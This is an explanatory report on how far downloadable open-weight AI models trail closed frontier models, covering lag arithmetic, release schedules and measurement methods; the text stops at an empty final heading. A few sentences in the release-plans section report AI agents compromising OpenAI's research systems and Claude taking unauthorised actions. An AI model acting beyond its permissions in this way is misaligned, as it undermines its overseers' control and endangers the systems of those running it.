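# Keeping pace with frontier AI developers from a downloaded model

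## What a downloaded model is, and what keeping pace means

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets the public download its weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing hardware can run such a model privately, alter it, and keep using it indefinitely. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish many of the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models lead the field, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access instead.

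A downloaded copy of a model doesn't improve after release, while the leading companies bring out better models every few months. An organisation that builds on someone else's model (an adopter) therefore has to decide whether falling behind matters and, if it does, what to do about it. People usually ask whether open models can "keep pace" with closed ones, which can mean several different achievements, some much harder than others.

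### Where the weights come from

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, so the largest open models have to run in a server room rather than on a laptop.

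Developers set the weights in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't yet much of an assistant. Developers track pretraining with a number called the pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw network can compress text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

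Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. A developer may continue training on examples from one field, such as radiology images, or may use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan says models learned through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model answers.

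Pretraining and post-training both adjust the same set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file therefore has the result of pretraining, the stage that needs the most computing power, and can continue post-training from there. The file doesn't include the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters, and an adopter who starts from the weights alone has to build or find the equivalent.

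### Open-weight, closed and open source

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. They can type into an app or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which sends requests to the model and returns its answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through these services, but the weights stay on the host's machines.

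"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use the two interchangeably. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, and gives OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. Full openness is rare among well-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen of them against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires.

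The missing data matters to an adopter who hopes to improve a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training data and code. An adopter can train the model further, but can't repeat the developer's pretraining with newer data or a corrected method.

Licences set limits too. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and resell the model, whereas Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and pass a $20 million threshold to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

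A developer cannot take back the weights of a downloaded model. Hosting sites can remove the file, but copies on other people's machines stay where they are. The developer also can't push improvements to those copies. A company that runs a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but Bengio and colleagues observe that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install the repaired version. An adopter therefore has a model that nobody else can withdraw or quietly change, but is responsible for keeping it up to date.

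### Snapshots, forks and two frontiers

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, downloaded on a given date. If someone other than the developer trains that snapshot further as a separate line, the result is a fork. A fork doesn't automatically include the developer's later work. An adopter that wants both that work and its own changes has to move its changes onto the developer's newer model, which is called rebasing.

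We can measure how far behind a snapshot is by comparing it with the public frontier, which is the best capability available on a given date in any released model, open or closed. An open model's lag is the time since closed models first reached its current level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days had passed since a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, reached the same score. By 3 December, the lag was 93 days.

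Kimi hadn't got any worse in those 29 days. The date on which a closed model first reached a given score never changes, so a fixed model's lag grows by one day every day, even if every closed developer stops work. It therefore helps to look at the score gap too, which is the difference in measured capability on one date. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. For a fixed model, this gap changes only when someone releases a better closed model.

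Developers also have unreleased models, and the best capability among these is the internal frontier. Outsiders have only limited information about it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees at both companies fear some of their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe to release. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton roughly estimated the gap between internal and public models, using a chart of Anthropic's models by the evaluation group METR. He compared the best internal model with the best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026, and the average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's own capability index. The estimate covers only one company over seven months, and index points don't convert neatly into months of lag. Still, it means that a lag measured against released models understates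 how far an adopter is from what the leading developers can already do.

### What an adopter can do with a snapshot

The simplest policy is to freeze the snapshot and keep using it unchanged. An organisation that has spent months checking a model against its own records has good reason to do this, because its test results stay valid only while the model stays the same. Where switching is easy, though, few people wait to adopt new models. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that most AI traffic in data from the web-hosting company Vercel ran on models less than two months old.

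An adopter can instead replace the snapshot whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model. This requires downloading and testing each new model, but no training. An adopter that has modified its snapshot must also reapply those changes to the new model.

The owner can also train the snapshot further, which creates a fork. Bengio and colleagues mention that people adapt open models this way for medical note-taking and legal drafting. A fork may improve a lot on the task its owner cares about while its general ability hardly changes, so how far behind it is can depend on which of the two is measured.

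### Holding the lag, shrinking it, and matching the frontier

A little algebra separates the things that people mean by keeping pace. Let *L* be the lag on the day of download and *t* the number of months since then. Let *p* be the progress that the adopter's model has made in the meantime, counted in months of frontier progress: if the model moves from the level closed models had in January to the level they had in April, *p* is three. Then

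lag after *t* months = *L* + *t* − *p*

Holding a constant lag requires *p* = *t*. The adopter has to make a month of frontier progress every month, which is already hard for anyone working alone. Shrinking the lag requires *p* > *t*, so the adopter must move faster than the leading developers. Matching the frontier requires *p* = *t* + *L*, because the adopter must make up the original deficit as well as everything the frontier has gained since the download.

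An adopter could stay three months behind the frontier for ten years and never have the best model. Whether that counts as success depends on what the adopter uses the model for. The delay may not matter to a hospital summarising discharge letters, but it may matter a great deal to a security team whose attackers use the newest models.

A disadvantage can grow even if the lag stays constant. If closed models improve by one point a month on some index, a three-month lag is a gap of three points. If progress speeds up to two points a month and the lag stays at three months, the gap becomes six points. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes this argument about the gap between developers' internal and public models, and the same arithmetic applies to open and closed models.

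### A hospital's year

Suppose a hospital downloads a model three months behind the best closed ones. (This lag is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the 2026 average as about four months.) Closed models improve steadily all year. A better open-weight model comes out every four months, each three months behind at release.

If the hospital freezes its snapshot, *p* stays at zero. If it replaces the snapshot, it switches on the day of each new release. If it trains a fork, its engineers make half a month of frontier progress per month, which is an arbitrary assumption. The table gives the lag in months under each policy.

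| Months since download | Freeze | Replace | Train further, at half the frontier's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7, then 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 11 | 7, then 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 11 | 14 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 7, then 3 | 9 |

The frozen model ends the year fifteen months behind and has not kept pace in any sense of the phrase. It still does the hospital's work as well as it did on the first day, which may be all anyone needs if the work hasn't changed.

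If the hospital replaces its model with each new open release, its lag behind the frontier climbs from three months to seven between releases, drops back to three with each release, and averages five. Mozilla similarly describes the real gap between open and closed models as one that resets every release cycle. The hospital's lag stays constant when measured from one release day to the next. But it never falls below three months, so the hospital never matches the frontier, even when it has just installed the best open model.

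Assuming a same-day switch is optimistic. If the hospital needs two months to test each new model before doctors use it, each model will be five months behind the frontier when it enters service and nine months behind when it is replaced.

The fork does better than either alternative for the first four months, until the first new release. After that it never leads again, even though its engineers work all year and the hospital that replaces its model trains nothing. At the assumed rate, the fork ends the year nine months behind the frontier. To hold the lag at three months, its engineers would have to double their rate to match the pace of the whole frontier. Catching up by the end of the year would require fifteen months of frontier progress in twelve.

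All these figures refer to released models. If developers' internal models were a steady two months ahead of their public ones, every number in the table would rise by two.

### Replacing depends on other people's releases

The hospital that replaces its model gets its progress free of charge from whoever publishes the next one, but it has no say in whether anyone does. If open releases stop after the one in month four, the hospital has nothing newer to switch to. Its lag then grows steadily, just as it would if the hospital had decided to freeze its model at that point, and reaches eleven months by month twelve.

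National AI projects already face this risk. According to the newsletter essay *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, six of them, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM, were built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, and many would have to find a different source for their next base model if Meta kept its future frontier models closed. Publishers change course in both directions. Lambert's October 2026 list of open-weight licences includes one for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Mozilla records that over the summer one of the big American developers began publishing weights again, and policymakers in Washington considered banning open models but decided against it.

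More depends on China, where observers have predicted a clampdown on open models since DeepSeek's open reasoning model appeared in January 2025. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

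In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through APIs and websites, so it would affect adopters who want the weights more than customers who rent access. It also does not cover technology already made public through open releases. A hospital could therefore keep running the model it has downloaded, and any restrictions would apply to later releases.

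## What developers' roadmaps and release schedules reveal

An adopter that relies on other people's releases needs some idea of when the next model will arrive and how much better it will be. Developers publish some of this information. OpenAI has set a date for an AI system that can do research, and Moonshot announces when its newest weights will be available to download. Adopters can estimate some of the rest from past release dates and independent predictions.

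### Roadmaps, schedules, trend lines and forecasts

A roadmap is a developer's published statement of which capabilities or releases it aims for, and when. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a brief one on a livestream in autumn 2025. According to The Information, he expected AI systems that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028.

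A release schedule lists dates for particular models. AI companies seldom announce these dates far ahead, so outsiders mostly have to work out the pattern from past launches. A trend line extends past measurements into the future, so if scores rose by one point a month last year, the line rises by one point a month next year. A forecast is a prediction that anyone can make, and it can draw on roadmaps, schedules and trend lines together.

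Trend lines and forecasts don't commit a developer to anything, and a company that misses an aim on its roadmap suffers little more than embarrassment. A dated promise about a finished model comes closest to a real commitment. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot put the model on its API on 23 October 2026, it promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them on that day, which only required uploading a model it had already built.

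Developers can also withdraw promises about how they will behave. Anthropic pledged to stop scaling up or deploying its models if they approached certain dangerous capabilities before it had adequate safety measures. PC Gamer reported that the company later dropped that pledge.

### How often new models come out

The table uses release dates and Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores from Epoch AI. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number.

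| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since the previous model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.2 |
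| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | | 145.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 82 | 148.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 83 | 151.6 |

OpenAI's intervals average 52 days but vary a lot. They are all whole weeks because OpenAI released all six models on a Thursday. Moonshot has been steadier. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). That was 88 days after K2.6, and K3.1 Pro followed 98 days later. K3.1 Pro still led the open models in Raschka's December comparison.

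An adopter who wants to run models privately has to measure the time between releases from the day the weights are published. Moonshot promised K3's weights by 27 July, ten days after the launch, and published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, twelve days after putting the model on the API. The July deadline and the November upload were exactly 100 days apart.

OpenAI's releases became less regular after April, and three new version numbers (GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2) appeared within about three months. In late August, OpenAI was writing about the performance of GPT-5.6 and had not yet released its next big model, Astra. By 23 October, Willison could compare Kimi's prices and scores with those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra.

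### Why frequent releases need not mean faster progress

The speed of progress depends on how much each release improves as well as how often releases come. GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored no higher, while GPT-5.2 came out only 28 days after GPT-5.1 and scored four points higher.

Anthropic's models show this even more clearly, because their release dates were evenly spaced. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 5.4 points more. Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after Opus 4.6 and scored only 0.9 points more. Someone who knew only the dates would have guessed that the two gains were about the same.

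Comparing OpenAI with Moonshot between 6 November 2025 and 23 April 2026 gives a similar result. OpenAI released five models, and its best score rose by 8.2 points. Moonshot released two after K2 Thinking, and its best score rose by 6.0 points. OpenAI made two and a half times as many releases, but its best score rose only about a third more. That difference is uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 155 to 166.

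A short interval between releases also doesn't mean that the developer built the new model quickly. GPT-5.5 appeared seven weeks after GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder. Companies work on several models at once. A company that starts a new model every two months will eventually release one every two months, even if each takes two years to build. Companies can also split the same improvement into smaller releases. Around the time of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI had just released five models in under six months, its chief scientist called AI progress surprisingly slow.

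### OpenAI's targets for automating research

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first of Pachocki's targets. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

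OpenAI wrote this definition and did the measuring, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test result. The words "under human direction" also matter, because over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI reported how often agents succeed without any help in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing code and then running it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

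| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages are estimates. For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and it excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the rate would fall if they delegated harder ones. Outside evidence supports the same trend. At METR, an evaluation group that tests publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing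 fast and becoming harder to measure.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than the time its staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users were spending $23,000 a day by November.

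Doubling the success rate on these tasks doesn't double the speed of research. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the individual measures suggest, because people will spend more time on whatever is hardest to automate and experiments need computing power however quickly someone writes the code. People still set priorities, and agents do very little high-level planning. Automated research could compound as each model helps to build the next, but an adopter can't convert a 46% success rate into an estimate in months.

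The March 2028 target also depends on whether OpenAI chooses to go at full speed. In the week of the September announcement, Pachocki published a separate post calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### How plans changed in 2026

OpenAI changed its release plans for Astra within a few weeks. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and added more restrictions. By 10 August, OpenAI was publicly holding Astra back but said it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*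 (2026). The model was available by 23 October, less than eleven weeks later.

The restrictions slowed work on Astra more than they slowed OpenAI as a whole. In the week after 7 August, the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used chips for other models instead, and that use rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

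Anthropic changed its plans as well. In mid-August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September it had paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. It had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

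On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and the company might extend the delay.

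Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. This pause is easily confused with the training delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release, but Amodei's essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), applies them to pretraining. The release pause has no announced end date and affects models that already exist, while the training delay affects one that Anthropic hasn't yet begun to pretrain.

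A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's training schedule. But Anthropic is also giving up staff time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

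The third measure is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants legislation requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

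The six-week training delay may hardly slow progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated its effect with a mathematical model of AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimate, which is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can keep improving its methods before the training run starts.

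The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland's median estimates are that a continued wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All these figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but they suggest that an adopter shouldn't expect a six-week training delay to give open models six weeks to catch up.

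### Models missing from the schedule

A release schedule omits models that a developer has built but not released. Anthropic's public models improved little in early 2026, with Opus 4.7 scoring less than a point above Opus 4.6. But the company had also built Claude Mythos, whose release it postponed in April because the model was so good at coding that it could help hackers, according to TPI Media Group. Some observers were sceptical, because a model that sounds too dangerous to release is also good publicity for a company thought to be preparing to sell shares.

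By August, Anthropic had a model, called Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than Mythos. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic tasks, and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It said it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release.

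Public roadmaps therefore understate how capable developers' internal models are. OpenAI's roadmap gives dates for two future abilities but doesn't describe what its best unreleased model can do today. A model such as Model 2 may never get a release date, even though it helps its developer build the models that do. Outside trackers can't supply the missing information either. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased but gives no ECI score for it.

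Even the developer may not know exactly how far ahead its internal models are. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Withholding a model can also make open models appear to be catching up. Suppose an open model is ten points behind the best closed model, and the closed developers then withhold all new models for three months. If the next open model scores four points higher, the public gap shrinks to six, even though the closed developers may have gained ten points internally over the same period.

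### How well earlier forecasts did

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, even though they have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

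Some forecasts were far too conservative. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most predictions. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

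Todd's explanation also shows how extending a trend can produce forecasts that are too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last. Todd often predicted a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who extends the early 2-point rise in a straight line will expect 12% after 10%, not 20%.

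Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes an unusually rapid rise to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, an estimate raised to about 75% after more data came in by July.

Todd's rule for company leaders is based on a single period in which AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. If progress slowed, the same leaders might prove much too optimistic. The rule is also based on their shorter-range predictions, so it is less reliable for a target several years away.

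### What an adopter can plan on

If a developer is already selling a model and promises to publish its weights on a set date, an adopter can safely plan around that date. For example, an adopter could have booked servers and testers for the week of 4 November as soon as Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

Past release intervals are a good enough guide for budgeting. If Moonshot publishes new weights about every 100 days, an adopter that needs 60 days to test a model will keep its testers busy for 60 days out of every 100. The adopter should leave some slack, because each of Moonshot's last three intervals was longer than the one before, and The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expects much longer gaps if it loses access to overseas chips.

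An adopter can't tell from the schedule whether the next model will be worth installing. A new version may add four points or none, so it makes sense to budget for testing each release and decide afterwards whether to switch. Customers of closed models have the same problem, and they may also have to wait for access, since OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first.

A capability target is best read as the early end of a range. In September 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher was 18 months away. Todd's rule would turn that into a range of 18 to 54 months, or March 2028 to March 2031. OpenAI also hasn't promised to sell the system or publish its weights. An adopter worried about well-equipped rivals or attackers should prepare for such systems to exist from 2028, but shouldn't rely on having one itself.

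## How the lag is measured, and why methods disagree

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary widely, even within 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April, was about two months behind according to its developer's test results. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model and put the lag at about eight months. Other methods give lags of four to ten months.

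| Method | Open models covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test results | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 |
| US government tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| US government tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 |
| Daily comparison of index scores | Best open model, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Timing of score thresholds, public benchmarks | Leading open models in 2026 | 4 to 6 |
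| Timing of score thresholds, private benchmarks | Leading open models in 2026 | 8 to 10 |

The methods use different tests, and they have different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

### Months behind and points behind

The lag in months can shrink while the score gap in points grows, or the reverse, because closed models don't improve at a steady speed.

Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in month 0. Closed models gain one point a month until month 6, three points a month until month 12, and half a point a month after that.

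| Month | Best closed score | Best open score | When closed models reached the open score | Lag in months | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 100 | Month 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 124 | 112 | Month 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 18 | 127 | 124 | Month 12 | 6 | 3 |

Between months 6 and 12, the lag falls from six months to four while the score gap doubles. Over the next six months, closed models improve more slowly, and the lag rises again while the score gap falls to three points.

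Something similar happened on a smaller scale in early 2026. When Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January, it was 5.7 months behind and 6.0 points below the best closed model in Epoch AI's table of ECI scores. By 23 April, after Moonshot released K2.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the lag had shrunk to 5.1 months but the gap had grown to 7.8 points. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3* about Moonshot's July model, which was probably about six months behind: "less months than before, but the months are denser now".

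Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and translated that lag into the length of task that a model can handle. It used METR's data on how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.74 (2^0.8). If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, an open model with this lag can handle tasks of about seven hours.

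### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag measures how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models have now. Adopters often care more about when open models will reach today's closed frontier, but nobody can measure that yet because it depends on models that don't exist.

A single case of catching up can answer either question, depending on the date we assign it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. That is how far behind open models were in January, and also how long they needed to catch up from September, though nobody knew that then.

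The two answers can be far apart for the same date. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the best open model in Epoch AI's table was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with an ECI score of 145.8. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score 3.7 months earlier, so the backward-looking lag was 3.7 months. No open model in the table matched GPT-5 until Kimi K2.6 arrived on 20 April 2026, 8.4 months after GPT-5. A forecast based on the backward-looking lag would have predicted a match by late November 2025.

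Averaging only the cases in which open models have already caught up doesn't help, because it leaves out every closed model they have yet to match, including those that will take longest. On 28 May 2026, for example, no open model in the table had reached the level of GPT-5.5 Pro. That model was 35 days old, so the lag was known only to be more than 35 days.

Forecasts that extend past measurements of the lag depend heavily on the data chosen. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the backward-looking lag on the main index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the line reached zero on that date. When Dborin instead averaged the lag over 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the line was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

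### Measuring one model's lag with the ECI

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI score of 151.6. We measure its lag from the release of the first closed model with a higher score. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.2. The first to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5, so K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind at release.

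K2.6's score is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The next table shows K2.6's lag at several possible scores, with every closed model's score held fixed.

| If K2.6's score were | First closed model above it | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 149.0 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 (the estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| 153.6 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
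| 155.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

A change of six points moves the lag from more than eight months to less than two and a half. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because some errors affect the models' scores in the same way. If the benchmarks overstate the ability of all recent models, for example, K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both score too high and their order may not change.

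### Epoch AI's daily comparison

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws benchmark scores at random from its full set, allowing the same score to come up more than once, and recalculates every model's ECI from that sample. It repeats this many times to see how much the ECIs vary. It compares two models only within the same repetition, so errors they share largely cancel.

An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. For example, if Epoch AI drew 1,000 samples, the open model would need to score higher in only 50 of them.

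For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI score among those released by that day. It then found the most recent date on which the best model in the world wasn't significantly better than that open model. The lag is the number of days between that date and the day being measured. It averaged four months over the period.

The 5% rule is lenient toward open models. When Epoch AI required an open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. This stricter rule is closer to what "reaching a level" ordinarily means. Poorer data can also make the lag look shorter under the 5% rule, because a model with few test results has a more uncertain score and can more easily clear the 5% bar.

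The score gap can be measured without a rule for when a model has caught up. Epoch AI subtracted the best open score from the best overall score on each day and averaged the results, which gave a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The gap on a particular date can be quite different from the average. Mozilla, for instance, put it at 5 points on 1 September.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points. It covered almost three years, starting in January 2023. The 2026 estimate covers only five months, so it depends much more on when a few models happened to come out.

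The scores also changed between the two estimates, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the older table and 140.6 in the newer one, although its weights had not changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so they appear to anchor the scale. Subtracting scores is therefore safest within a single table. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 and two other closed models had scored higher, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An adopter still using K2.6 was therefore about 14 points or more behind, though recalculation makes that figure approximate.

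### CAISI's tests and item response theory

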